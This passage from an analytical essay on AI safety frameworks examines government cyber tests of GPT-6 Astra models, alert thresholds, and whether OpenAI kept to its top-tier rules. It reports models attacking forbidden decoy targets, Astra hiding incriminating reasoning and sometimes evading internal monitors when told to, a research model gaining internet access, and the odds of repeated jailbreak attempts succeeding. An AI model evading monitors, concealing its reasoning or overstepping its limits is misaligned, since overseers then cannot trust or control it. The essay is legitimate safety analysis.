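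A hard test can also give too little warning. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the institute's most difficult simulated network, which has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra broke into it in all 11 of its completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With 11 successes out of 11, the true success rate in these conditions is very likely above

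0.05^(1/11) ≈ 76%

The score went from zero to nearly perfect in one generation of models, with no intermediate scores to signal the change. A test with partial credit, or a series of increasingly difficult networks, would better show how close a model is to a threshold.

AISI believes its results support the Critical rating, but the test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right way to measure ability but does not show what an ordinary user could do.

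Google DeepMind tries to allow for late or imperfect tests. Its framework defines critical capability levels, and its early-warning tests have a lower alert threshold, meant to catch a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added "tracked" levels in some areas. OpenAI's automated tests, by contrast, indicate that a model may already have reached a threshold, although the company also promises to start on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross one. An alert threshold only works if it is far enough below the critical level that a model cannot pass both between tests. Anthropic gave up its sixfold margin because it could not measure that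 distance well, and the jump from Sol to Astra suggests that the distance would have to be large.

### Whether the top tier worked

On a favourable reading, the Astra release is what a tiered scheme should produce. OpenAI found the risk in its own tests before release, published the news within a day, stopped work that lacked the new controls and delayed a valuable product. It chose the most restrictive tier although the evidence was debatable. A Critical rating benefits OpenAI by advertising a powerful model, but it also brought real restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that only a small group of testers would get the advanced functions at first, and that OpenAI accepted this would also hold back some legitimate defensive work.

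The safeguards improved as well. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. In decoy tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. OpenAI also began monitoring all outside use of Astra that involves tools.

On a less favourable reading, OpenAI did not fully follow the instruction to halt development until it had specified safeguards for Critical. It stopped only the parts of Astra's development that failed its new security requirements and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it confirmed the rating. It then decided which safeguards a Critical model needed, judged that Astra had them, and released it, all in under four weeks. The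 promised update to the framework had not arrived by 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, when OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

OpenAI can reply that the instruction applied only once a model was Critical, and that it had described the necessary protections by 1 September. Since 2025 the framework had not banned the release of Critical models, so the release did not break the rules. But a safeguard standard constrains a company much less when the company writes it with a finished model waiting for release. By contrast, Colorado's engineers knew how large a spillway Equalizer Dam would need before its owner had worked out how to pay for it. Outsiders had no earlier standard to compare with the safeguards OpenAI chose for Astra.

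The less favourable reading is stronger on the procedure, and the favourable one on what OpenAI actually did to Astra. Which matters more depends on how well the safeguards work, and that is harder to judge than the rating. A refusal rate of 91.5% still lets through about one jailbreak attempt in twelve. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and other filters and account bans stand behind the refusals, so the true figure could be much lower. Monitoring is a further layer, but OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to.

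The research safeguards also needed more work after the release. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for research, staff use and public release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next.
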